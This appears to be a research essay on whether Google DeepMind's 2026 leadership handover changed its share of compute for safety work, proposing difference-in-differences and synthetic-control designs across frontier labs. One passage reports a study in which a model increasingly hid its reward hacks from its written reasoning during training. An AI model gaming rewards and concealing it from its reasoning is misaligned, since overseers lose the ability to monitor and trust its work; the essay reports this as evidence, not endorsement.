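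Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left after 27 years at Google. He and three other senior researchers founded Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* called the day's changes the biggest overhaul of AI executives since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Altman returned within five days, but Kavukcuoglu has kept the job, so researchers at least have a lasting change to study.

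### Did Hassabis choose to go?

Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to concentrate on the big picture as AGI approached, and Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed such a role. Google told Axios that the change was unrelated to Dean's departure, and it did not attribute the change to delayed models. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026), two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a tech executive.

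Three DeepMind engineers gave Nolan a different account, saying that Google was moving power from London to its headquarters in Mountain View, California. One of them said Google usually responds to underperformance with "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

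If Hassabis left for personal reasons at a time of his own choosing, his departure resembles an ordinary retirement, and Google's commercial troubles merely coincided with it. If the engineer is right, weak models caused both the change of leader and a new division of compute. A safety team could then have lost chips even if Hassabis's successor was as worried as he was.

Neither set of sources is ideal. People who know Hassabis's thinking are probably on good terms with him, and engineers don't usually attend the meetings where Google decides who runs DeepMind. Both accounts could also be partly true, because competition may have made the job less appealing to him. *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), a Chinese article from 虎嗅网 about DeepMind's ethics research, reports that Hassabis has conceded that fierce commercial rivalry departed from his original plan to weigh each step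 in AI more carefully. Even if he left freely, Google was thinking about the AI race. One executive told Albergotti that people there expected the new management to speed up AI development.

### What had gone wrong beforehand

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Google put chat and search ahead of coding, according to one of its engineers |
| April 2026 | Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks |
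| May 2026 | Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised it for June. London staff began a campaign for a union |
| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left for Anthropic in the same week. Alex Turner resigned from the safety team |
| Mid-July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro missed another release date |
| July 22, 2026 | Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for the first time since its 2004 listing |
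| August 5, 2026 | Hassabis handed over to Kavukcuoglu |

Google's revenue had risen 24 percent to $120 billion in the quarter, and it was spending heavily on data centers. But its models were roughly six months behind the best on coding, which Albergotti described as the use that consumes most computing power. By August coding had become a "big focus" inside the lab, an engineer told Nolan. A lab trying to catch up on coding has a reason to move chips and researchers to it from any other project, including safety research, whoever is in charge.

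The June departures continued the bidding war of 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic were now both preparing to go public, which gave staff another reason to leave. Employees told Nolan that colleagues were hurrying to join the two companies before the listings, hoping to make a fortune from the shares. Google responded with large retention bonuses for some staff.

The Pentagon agreement, which allowed the military to use Gemini for any lawful government purpose, led at least one safety researcher to resign. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, said the deal had triggered his resignation. He had lobbied internally for months and tried to enlist Dean. He left while Hassabis was still chief executive, so a study comparing safety headcount in 2025 and 2027 would wrongly attribute his departure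 to the handover.

The agreement is also a reason to doubt how much Hassabis controlled. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms ruled out military use, according to 虎嗅网. Google signed the new agreement while Hassabis ran the lab, whatever he thought of it. If he had similarly little say over compute, replacing him would change the safety budget very little.

### When did Kavukcuoglu take over?

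Google began to shift authority more than a year before the announcement. In June 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu the new title of chief AI architect and made him a direct report, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Kavukcuoglu was to move from London to California and remain chief technology officer under Hassabis, so for a time he reported to both men. An engineer told Nolan that Google had slowly been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google moved its AI power to California* that oversight of Gemini moved there with Kavukcuoglu. The Information concluded that the August announcement meant little, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day.

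If the handover was gradual, comparing safety spending before and after August 5 would understate the effect of the change in leader. Suppose DeepMind's safety allocation was 8 percent under Hassabis and would be 6 percent with Kavukcuoglu in full control. If Kavukcuoglu already had three quarters of the control by August 4, the share would already have fallen to 6.5 percent. An analyst comparing July with September would find a fall of half a percentage point and miss the earlier fall of 1.5 points.

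June 2025 isn't obviously a better start date, because Hassabis kept the top job and presumably a good deal of authority. Control of safety work may also have moved on a different schedule. The accounts of the gradual shift concern Gemini, consumer products and reporting lines in general. If the safety teams still got their budget from Hassabis until his last day in charge, August 5 is the right date for them, though not for Gemini.

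### What the two had said about catastrophe

Hassabis's concern about catastrophic risk is well documented. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and Albergotti listed preventing accidental catastrophic harm from AI among the things Hassabis cares about most, next to science.

Kavukcuoglu's views on AI risk are harder to determine. In an undated article from before the handover, Google Cloud reported that he had compared developing AI to designing airplanes or bridges. An engineer who fears human extinction could make that comparison, but so could one worried about chatbots giving bad medical advice. The comparison shows that he considers safety part of good engineering, but not how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or what he would give up to avoid one. He studied under Yann LeCun, who dismisses extinction risk, and then worked with Hassabis for 13 years, but neither association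 shows what he believes.

In an interview published on November 29, almost four months after he took charge, he said Google would keep human oversight to reduce the risks of more capable systems, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The head of any large lab would be expected to say something similar.

So the handover may have reduced worry at the top of DeepMind, but by an unknown amount that could be close to zero. Hassabis also probably keeps some influence over safety, because he chairs the lab and advises Kavukcuoglu on models and research.

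### Faster releases and a longer safety report

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, eight weeks after the handover. Google made it generally available on October 13 and had released four Gemini 4 models by November 18, an average of one every 12 days. Hassabis had praised the progress of Gemini 4 in his August message, and Google said at the time that it was already training the model, so the new manager may not be the reason for these releases, even though they followed a spring and summer of missed deadlines.

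A safety team of constant size can fall behind when its lab releases models faster, even if nobody changes the safety budget. If 40 people test models before release, they have 3,600 person-days for each model with a release every 90 days, but only 480 with a release every 12 days. Related models can share many of the same tests, so the true loss would be smaller.

On October 13 Google also published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and it issued a 217-page safety report the same month. Google had done worse at least once under Hassabis, when in April 2025 it published the safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. An AI governance expert called that document "meager" and "worrisome", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

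Documents from the months in between make it unlikely that Kavukcuoglu takes safety more seriously than Hassabis did, although those two documents alone might suggest it. While Hassabis was in charge, Google published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research, along with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google had updated the framework behind that report in September 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has long sections on loss of control and independent outside testing, continuing a trend that began before the handover.

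One result in the report is more interesting as a sign of priorities. Google's researchers studied reward hacking, which is when a model scores well by a trick instead of doing the task as intended. They examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model left 11.2 percent of its reward hacks unmentioned in its reasoning at the start of the run and 36.4 percent by the end, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Few customers would pay for that finding, and it doesn't make Google look good, so it is some evidence that research without an obvious commercial purpose continued after the handover. The evidence isn't strong, because the researchers used an existing run, may have needed little new compute, and may have begun the analysis before August.

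### No news about the safety teams is not news of no change

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the safety teams in his August message. That doesn't show that the teams stayed the same. Managers often settle the details of a reorganization weeks after they announce it, and they rarely announce that a small team's share of compute has fallen.

The lack of reports of a safety cut is evidence against one only to the extent that outsiders would have heard about it. If there was an even chance in August that Google would cut its safety teams, and a 30 percent chance that such a cut would have become public by December, then hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 50 percent to about 41 percent. Reports can take a long time to appear. OpenAI's managers were refusing the Superalignment team's requests for compute from 2023 on, but Kahn's account of the refusals appeared only after the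 team had closed in May 2024.

Showing that nothing changed would require two measurements of the same quantity, one from before August and one from after, that are nearly equal and precise enough to rule out a meaningful cut. A long safety report can't substitute for these measurements.

Information about who does the safety work is limited. Anca Dragan, who wrote the October post with Raluca Ada Popa, was leading DeepMind's safety and alignment research well before the handover, which suggests some continuity. But on September 13, Fraga (2026) reported in *Pesquisador da DeepMind deixa equipe de segurança e alerta para riscos* that a researcher had left the safety team and warned about the next five years of AI. DeepMind has more than 6,000 staff, according to Briefly's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is steering Google's AI*. If 120 of them worked on safety, losing both Turner and this researcher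 would lower the safety share from 2 percent to 1.97 percent. Two resignations are too few to establish a trend, though they may matter a lot if the people who left were hard to replace.

DeepMind also became more vocal about AGI. On September 16 it launched the DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis leads with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Its early essays include one by Rohin Shah and Dragan in favor of keeping models' reasoning readable. They criticized OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in readability and warned that competition weakens the incentive to do better, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview with Legg. Google gives up little by criticizing a rival. Safety work measured by the number of publications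 might still appear to increase after August, partly because Hassabis had more time to write.

### A disturbed autumn

An undisturbed year after the handover would have helped, but OpenAI announced its two-week training pause only 13 days later. Three larger events followed.

In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. According to a Chinese-language report by 凤凰网, Legg told the Financial Times that the proposal was "worth considering" but that its details needed serious discussion. If Google moved compute to safety work in the following weeks, it might have been preparing for a coordinated slowdown that every large lab was discussing.

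On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Google and five other companies had later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. This deadline complicates measurement because Google could meet it by hiring people or by relabeling staff who already did the work, and either would raise a headcount based on team names within five months of the handover.

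Then AI shares fell. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent on November 5 alone, according to The Next Web, while investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. When capital is expensive, managers have a reason to cut work that brings in no revenue. Alphabet is probably less exposed than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has a large advertising business. But it planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, The News International reported, and its free cash flow was already negative.

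The slowdown call and the accord probably push safety allocation up, and the fall in share price probably pushes it down, so together they could completely hide an effect of the handover. Suppose the new leadership lowered DeepMind's safety allocation by 1 percentage point, the accord raised it by 1.5 points, and the fall in share price lowered it by 0.5 points. Accurate figures would then show the same allocation in December as in July, even though the handover had reduced it.

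Amodei's call came about six weeks after the handover, so fortnightly compute figures would give at most three readings in between. If single readings typically differ from their average by 2 percentage points, three readings on each side of August 5 could detect only a change of about 3.3 points or more. A full year of earlier readings would lower that threshold to about 2.4 points, still large for a share that may be only a few percent.

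### Records worth keeping now

Unlike the 2023 merger of Brain and DeepMind, the 2026 handover is only four months old, so Google should still be able to reconstruct much of what happened if it keeps the records.

The most useful document would be DeepMind's compute plan for the second half of 2026, as it stood on August 4, because a plan made before the handover is the closest thing to a record of what the old leadership would have done. If the plan allocated 6 percent of research compute to safety in the autumn and safety received 5 percent, the difference would come from something after August 4, either the new leadership or the events of the autumn. OpenAI's 2023 compute promise was a much worse baseline. The plan would be less useful if Kavukcuoglu had already written most of it, so a researcher would also need to know who approved the safety teams' budget in each quarter since June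 2025.

Logs of compute use by project, starting before June 2025, would show whether safety's share of compute fell gradually while authority was moving to California or dropped suddenly after August 2026. The logs should also cover coding and long-term science. If every project except coding lost compute in the same month, the race to catch up is a better explanation for the cut to safety than anyone's beliefs about catastrophe.

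Counting staff by activity is urgent because of the December 31 deadline. Google could list now who spends most of their time on safety, then count the same activities again once the new team exists. For each Gemini release, it could also record how many days the testers had, what they found and whether anyone delayed the launch as a result.

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu could each write down, separately and under seal, how likely they think a catastrophe is and what share of compute they would give to safety under the present pressures. Their answers would come four months after the handover, and the autumn's events may have changed their views, so internal memos from before August would be better evidence where they exist. Both men are still at the company and know its budget, so researchers can ask them about the same decision.

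Outsiders have one usable baseline, the grades that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, weeks before the handover. Its reviewers also flagged the industry's turn toward military AI as a growing risk. If the next edition keeps the same questions and reports DeepMind's answer to each, readers could exclude any change in the grade that came from military contracts signed before Kavukcuoglu took over.

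## What comparing labs over time could add

Google DeepMind's records could show whether its safety allocation fell after August 2026, but not what would have happened if Hassabis had stayed. Other labs can help estimate that, because many of the same commercial shocks affected them while their leaders stayed in place. Comparing two labs on a single date, one with worried leaders and one without, is not enough. Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious pair, but Anthropic's founders differed from the people they left behind at OpenAI in more than their beliefs, so a difference in safety allocation between the two labs has several possible causes.

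### How Anthropic's founding sorted people

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and in July 2019 accepted $1 billion from Microsoft (Kahn, 2019). Amodei left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually joined him at Anthropic (Guo, Ao and colleagues, *Anthropic*).

Accounts of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI differ. The press report that traced the split to the Microsoft investment relied on "two people familiar with the split", according to a passage quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*. Amodei has called that explanation "False", though he said there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He also denied that he had objected to selling products. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the founders left because they didn't think OpenAI's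 leaders were serious enough about building AI safely. Business Today (2026) reported that in June 2026 he attributed the split to a lack of shared vision and trust. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by Keach Hagey, adds that he had felt sidelined and insufficiently recognized.

Whatever the reasons for the split, it left OpenAI and Anthropic with different leaders' beliefs, staff and funding all at once. Some of the researchers most worried about AI risk left OpenAI for Anthropic, whose chief executive shared their worry, while OpenAI kept its Microsoft funding. If Anthropic now gave 12 percent of its research compute to safety and OpenAI gave 4 percent, the 8-point gap would reflect the leaders' beliefs, the researchers' preferences about what to work on and how each company earns its money, so some of it would probably remain if the two chief executives swapped jobs.

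Amodei described the two labs to the Council on Foreign Relations as "almost a side-by-side experiment", but people chose their lab rather than being assigned to one at random. As one example, he said Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was. He said the delay had real commercial consequences. This is decent evidence that the leaders' worry affected a decision, but Anthropic had no customers to lose at the time, so the same leaders might have found a delay harder a few years later.

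### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences avoids part of this problem, because it compares how much each lab *changed* and ignores how much safety work each did to begin with. If lab A got new leaders and comparison lab B kept its old ones, the estimate is:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose a price war starts, lab A changes its leaders, and its safety share falls from 10 to 6 percent. Over the same months, lab B's share falls from 8 to 7 percent. Lab A lost 4 points and lab B lost 1, so the estimated effect of the leadership change is −3 points.

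The estimate is right only if lab A would also have lost 1 point under its old leaders. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) points out that the assumption allows the two groups to differ for reasons that also affect who gets the treatment, as long as those reasons add the same amount to the outcome before and after. A lab full of worried researchers can therefore serve as a comparison for one without them if the researchers raise its safety share by a constant amount. If they also resist cuts more strongly when money is short, the trends are not parallel, and sorting biases this comparison as it did the comparison of levels.

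Unequal exposure to the shock causes the same trouble. If the price war hits lab A twice as hard as lab B, it would have cost lab A 2 points under any leaders, and the leadership change accounts for only −2. In general:

effect = change at A − e × change at B

Here *e* is lab A's exposure divided by lab B's. The effect of new leaders is −3 if *e* is 1 and zero if *e* is 4, so the same figures can support a large effect or none, and nobody has measured *e*. An analyst could estimate it from earlier shocks that hit both labs while neither changed leaders, but each lab has been through only a few of those, and *e* may differ between, for example, a price war and a chip shortage.

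Ranking two labs by their exposure to a commercial shock is easier than measuring how much their exposure differs. Roth and colleagues describe a method by Ye, Keele and others that needs only the ranking. It uses two comparison groups, one more exposed than the treated group and one less. Suppose lab A changed leaders and lost 4 points, while lab B, which is less exposed, lost 1 and lab C, which is more exposed, lost 3. Lab A would then have lost between 1 and 3 points without the leadership change, so the effect of the change is between −3 and −1 points. The ranking depends on the shock. Google's advertising revenue protects it when capital becomes expensive, but made it more vulnerable than most when chatbots began to compete with search.

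Measuring changes in percentage points or in proportions can also reverse the estimated effect. Suppose the safety share falls from 12 to 9 percent at lab A, which has new leaders, and from 4 to 2 percent at lab B, which doesn't. In percentage points, lab A lost 3 and lab B lost 2, so the estimated effect of the new leaders is a 1-point decrease. But if the shock cuts every lab's share by the same proportion, lab A should have fallen by half, as lab B did, to 6 percent. The estimated effect is then a 3-point increase. Roth and colleagues warn that trends that are parallel in one unit are generally not parallel in the other. The choice of unit matters less when labs start at similar levels, which is a reason to avoid comparing the lab with the most safety work to the one with the least.

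The "before" measurement also has to come from before the new leaders had any influence, which at Google DeepMind may mean before June 2025.

### Using the years before the change

Nobody can observe how lab A's safety spending would have changed under its old leaders, so *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) calls the parallel trends assumption "fundamentally untestable". Researchers can only check whether the labs' spending moved in parallel before the leadership change.

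Passing this check doesn't show that a change of leader caused a later divergence in safety spending. Roth and colleagues repeat Kahn-Lang and Lang's example of boys' and girls' average heights, which rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Boys have bar mitzvahs at 13, but these don't cause the divergence. Similarly, two labs' safety spending could move together for years and then diverge because one lab prepared to sell shares in the same months as it changed its chief executive.

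The check is also weak when data are noisy. Lab A's share might drift steadily downward relative to lab B's even if the leadership change has no effect. If the drift is just large enough for the check to detect it half the time, and the data are equally precise before and after the change, the comparison will also show a "significant" effect of the new leaders half the time. Under the usual 5 percent threshold, a researcher would expect that one time in 20. Callaway and Sant'Anna found evidence against parallel trends in their own data on minimum wages and teenage employment in US states, even after adjusting for differences between the states, and advised readers to interpret their results with care. Data on a handful of labs would rarely be good enough to reveal such a problem.

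If no single lab moved in parallel with lab A, a weighted mixture of several might have. The *synthetic control* method, which Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced to estimate what terrorism cost the economy of the Basque Country, builds such a mixture. As Lei and Sudijono (2024) describe in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, the researcher gives each comparison unit a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, and chooses the weights that make the mixture resemble the treated unit as closely as possible before the event. The mixture's later path is then used as an estimate of what would have happened to the treated unit without the event.

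| Safety share (percent) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After A's leadership change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B | 12 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Lab C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Half B, half C | 10 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Lab A | 10 | 9 | 11 | 6 |

In this made-up case, neither lab B nor lab C alone matches lab A, but their average matches it exactly for three years. The average then falls to 8 percent and lab A falls to 6 percent, so the estimated effect is −2 percentage points.

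Real labs are unlikely to fit so well. A weighted average can't exceed its highest value, so no mixture of other labs can match the lab with the largest safety share. *Distributional synthetic controls* (2020) notes that if the mixture fits badly before the event, a gap afterward doesn't indicate a causal effect. A good fit can also be luck when there are only three readings to match. The Basque study had 16 other regions to draw on, and a study of a California tobacco tax had 38 other states. A study of frontier AI would have about four other labs, and each has changed its strategy more often in three years than most regions change their economy in 20.

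### Leadership changes on different dates

Leadership changed at OpenAI in November 2023, at Meta in June 2025 and at Google DeepMind in August 2026. Economists used to estimate a single effect from such cases with one regression that gives every unit and every period its own average. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains Goodman-Bacon's finding that this estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups and two periods. Some of these comparisons use an already treated unit as the control for one treated later, and they can give badly wrong results if the effect grows over time.

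In a hypothetical case where commercial conditions don't change, lab M gets new leaders in 2025, who lower its safety share by 1 point that year and by another 3 points in 2026. Lab G gets new leaders in 2026, who lower its share by 1 point that year. An analyst who uses lab M as the comparison for lab G in 2026 calculates an effect of −1 − (−3) = +2 points, so new leaders appear to have raised the safety share even though both sets of new leaders lowered it.

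Callaway and Sant'Anna group units by when they changed and estimate a separate effect for each group in each later period, comparing it only with units that have not changed. The researcher then decides how to average these effects. The method works well when many unchanged units remain. By August 2026 OpenAI and Meta had changed leaders, which left Anthropic and perhaps Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as comparisons for Google DeepMind. Meta could serve as a third only if the effects of its 2025 change had already stabilized.

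The method also assumes that once a unit changes, it stays changed. That is reasonable for a minimum wage law but not for OpenAI, where Altman returned within days and the safety leaders changed again in 2026. Caetano and colleagues exclude any unit that changed before the data begin, because its path before the change is unknown. If the labs' comparable compute logs started in January 2026, this rule would exclude both Meta and OpenAI.

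Averaging across labs could also hide the effect of beliefs, because the leadership changes probably moved beliefs in different directions. Wang was more worried about catastrophe than LeCun, while Kavukcuoglu may be less worried than Hassabis. If the safety share rose by 2 points at Meta and fell by 2 at Google DeepMind, the average change would be zero even if beliefs explained both. Researchers would need to record the expected direction for each lab, based on what its leaders said beforehand, and then check whether safety work moved that way.

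### When labs hire from one another

Difference-in-differences also assumes that a change at one lab doesn't affect the others. That assumption can easily fail, as it did when Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced on May 28, 2024 that he was joining Anthropic (Bloomberg, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic*, 2024). He wrote that he was going there to "continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024). His new team was to work on supervising AI systems whose output people can't easily check, on using weaker models to train stronger ones, and on automating alignment research.

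When safety researchers move between labs, difference-in-differences can overstate the effect on the lab they left. Suppose two labs each have 50 safety researchers among 500 staff, or 10 percent. The first lab changes its leaders, and 10 of its safety researchers leave for the second. The share falls to 8.2 percent at the first lab (40 of 490) and rises to 11.8 percent at the second (60 of 510). Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −3.6 points, about twice the first lab's 1.8-point fall, because the comparison lab gained the same people. The two labs together still have 100 safety researchers among 1,000 staff.

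An analyst who knows who moved can correct for this by leaving the 10 arrivals out of the second lab's figures. The estimate is then −1.8 points, the true loss at the first lab. The total, which didn't change, may matter more to someone who cares about safety work across the industry. But some work may still be lost, because researchers who move need time to become productive and may give up projects that depended on their old lab's models.

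Press coverage of Leike's move would not have been enough to make the correction. Data Phoenix relayed a report that Anthropic researchers who already worked on supervising advanced AI would move under Leike, so not all of his team was new staff. OpenAI said it had spread the Superalignment work across its research, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). Counting by team name would have shown OpenAI losing a whole team and Anthropic gaining one, although fewer people had changed employers than that count would suggest.

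Labs also copy one another, which has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too small. Anthropic was the first to adopt a responsible scaling policy, a plan that requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within a few months. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because staff and customers reward them. Suppose a worried new chief executive raises a lab's safety share by 2 points and its rivals respond by raising theirs by 1. Difference-in-differences would give an estimate of 1 point, which is half the effect on that lab and leaves out the increase at its rivals.

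*The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) keeps affected units in the comparison and estimates the effect on them along with the effect on the treated unit. It still needs some units that the event did not affect. Frontier labs compete for the same few thousand researchers and watch each other's releases closely, so probably none of them is unaffected.

### A comparison inside each lab

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing how hard a commercial shock hit each lab. Other research at the same lab can help to show this. A lab that runs short of money or chips has a reason to cut every project that brings in no revenue, such as long-term work in biology or mathematics, whereas leaders who stop worrying about catastrophe have a reason to cut safety work in particular. Comparing the two kinds of research within each lab, and then comparing the labs, is what economists call *triple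 differences*:

effect = (safety change − other research change at A) − (safety change − other research change at B)

Suppose, as before, that a price war hits lab A twice as hard as lab B, and that both labs also do other research that earns no revenue.

| Share of research compute (percent) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, safety | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Lab A, other research without revenue | 10 | 8 | −2 |
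| Lab B, safety | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Lab B, other research without revenue | 8 | 7 | −1 |

Safety lost 2 points more than the other research at lab A, while the two lost the same amount at lab B. The estimated effect is therefore −2 points, which is correct, and the analyst didn't need to know that lab A was twice as exposed.

Lab B is still necessary because some events affect safety work but not other work. If a new law led both labs to add 1 point of safety testing, the gap within lab A would shrink to −1, and an analyst who looked only at lab A would report half the true effect. The law would also produce a gap of +1 at lab B, and subtracting that from lab A's gap gives the true effect of −2.

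The method fails if the price war would have affected the two kinds of research unequally even under the old leaders. Safety work that customers want, such as making an agent reliable enough to handle someone's email, should survive budget cuts better than pure mathematics does. Including it would make a lab's leaders look more committed to safety than they are, so the safety side of the comparison should include only work with no commercial value. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a good candidate for the early years. Amodei said it had no commercial value for Anthropic for about the first four years, though the company funded a team throughout. He also said that commercial value was beginning to appear, so a project that qualifies for the comparison in 2022 may no longer qualify by 2027.

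The other research used for comparison must also be unaffected by commercial competition. If a lab under pressure moves chips from safety to new training methods, the resulting gap in compute looks like a change in leaders' beliefs. Video generation is a doubtful comparison because it can become a product. Long-term science is better, though a lab may still favor projects that attract publicity before a share sale.

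New leaders may also change the other long-term research. A chief executive who is impatient with all long-term work might cut both kinds by 1 point, and cut safety by another point because of doubts about the risk. The triple-difference estimate would be −1, which is correct for the effect of beliefs about risk but only half of the appointment's total effect on safety. The method can also overstate the effect. If a more worried leader moves 2 points from long-term science to safety, the estimate would be a gain of 4, because safety rises by 2 while science falls by 2. Checking where the extra compute came from would reveal this.

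Nobody can yet do the calculation for a frontier lab, because no lab publishes both figures. OpenAI's video and image teams and Meta's FAIR come closest to a comparison group, but the only evidence on them is press accounts of lost compute or jobs.

### How much six labs can prove

More frequent measurements reduce noise, but they don't separate the effect of a leadership change from that of another event that hits only that lab in the same month. Roth and colleagues describe the same problem in policy studies that compare a few states, where surveying more residents doesn't average out a shock to a whole state. The usual formulas for statistical significance rely on having many independent states or, in this case, many independent labs.

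A placebo test doesn't need those formulas. The researcher pretends that each of the other labs changed its leaders on the same date, repeats the whole calculation for each, and checks how many of the results are as large as the real one. Even if the real result is the largest of the six, that would happen one time in six if new leaders made no difference and each lab was equally likely to be the one that changed. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance, therefore can't fall below 1/6, or about 17 percent. Reaching the usual 5 percent would take at least 20 labs.

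Lei and Sudijono developed a finer version of the test that leaves out two units at a time, which produces many more reference results from the same data. For the California tobacco tax, it gave a p-value of 0.024, compared with 0.026 for the ordinary test. In their simulations, false alarms were rarer than the guaranteed maximum rate. But with six labs and a 5 percent threshold, that maximum is still 1 in 6.

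Assuming that every lab was equally likely to change leaders is also generous. Boards and founders act when something is wrong, and some labs have had more trouble than others. If lab A had a 1 in 3 chance of being the one that changed, the best possible p-value is 1/3. Lei and Sudijono found that the California result loses its significance if the chances depart from equality by more than a factor of about 1.4. The differences between AI labs are very likely larger than that.

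Combining several leadership changes would help more than refining the test. Suppose three of the six labs changed leaders, each on a different date. There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to assign the three dates to labs, so if the real assignment gives the strongest result, the p-value is 1/120, or 0.8 percent. This assumes that all 120 assignments were equally likely. It would also require comparable records from all six labs from before the earliest change until after the latest, and a prediction for each lab of whether safety work should rise or fall. The three changes would be those at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, but usable records from 2023 may no longer exist.

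A useful check within one lab is to shift the date of the change, as Jones and Olken did with leaders' deaths. If a pretend date a year earlier also gives an effect of about −3 points, the method finds effects of that size even without the change. But this check allows few separate trials, because four years of fortnightly readings contain only six non-overlapping stretches with eight readings on each side of a pretend date.

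Rambachan and Roth take a different approach, which Roth and colleagues recommend as standard practice. It accepts that the trends were probably not parallel and works out how far from parallel they would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The assumption is:

error after the change ≤ M × largest error before the change

The "error" is how far lab A's change departs from lab B's in a period for reasons other than the leadership change. Suppose that in the years before the change, the gap between the two labs' safety shares never moved by more than 1 point from one period to the next, and the estimated effect is −3. With an *M* of 1, the true effect lies between −4 and −2. With an *M* of 2, it lies between −5 and −1. The range first includes zero when *M* reaches 3, so someone who denies that the new leaders cut safety work has to believe that lab A suffered a disturbance three times as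 large as any before. (Allowing for noise in the readings would widen all these ranges.)

Whether that is plausible depends on what was happening at the time. Roth and colleagues note that a result that survives an *M* of 2 is very solid in a calm period but much less so at the start of a recession larger than anything in the earlier data. The autumn of 2026 was not calm, so an *M* of 3 might be plausible for Google DeepMind's handover. This kind of bound is still more informative than a p-value of 1/6, because readers can compare it with what they know about the events.

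### A design that labs could start now

The natural sample is the five largest frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. A sixth would be worth adding if it trains large models for similar customers. A Chinese developer could be the sixth, but it faces different chip limits and rules, so it may be a poor guide to what Google would have done. Safe Superintelligence is unsuitable for now because all its work may count as safety.

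Google DeepMind's handover is the best of the leadership changes to study, with Anthropic and SpaceXAI as the main comparisons, though both have drawbacks. Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026 and has hired from the other labs, and SpaceXAI differs from Google in almost everything except the scale of its models. The bracketing method would help if researchers could agree that one of the two is more exposed than Google to expensive capital and the other less.

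The main measure should be the share of research compute used for safety, strictly defined, with the share of research staff who do safety work as a check. Anthropic's published estimate of about 6 percent is a possible starting point for the compute figure. Each lab would report safety work that earns no revenue separately from product testing, and would do the same for its other research that earns no revenue.

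Comparisons need more readings than a study of one lab, because every extra series adds noise. For a single lab, the number of readings needed on each side was 8σ²/d², where σ is the typical variation in a reading and *d* is the change to detect. With *k* comparison labs and a second kind of research in each, it becomes:

n ≥ 16 × (1 + 1/k) × σ² / d²

If σ is 2 points and there are two comparison labs, detecting a 2-point effect takes 24 fortnightly readings, or 48 weeks of figures, in both the earlier and later periods. The records would have to run until July 2027, and they would have to start in July 2024 if the earlier period must end before June 2025, when Kavukcuoglu began to gain authority. Like the simpler formula, the formula used here assumes that readings are independent, though noise shared by the labs would cancel out.

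Researchers should collect the commercial variables alongside these figures: revenue growth, free cash flow, unmet demand for compute, how far the lab's best model trails the leading model, and how many researchers the lab loses to rivals. They should measure each lab's exposure to commercial shocks using data from before the leadership change, so that it doesn't include damage the new leaders did.

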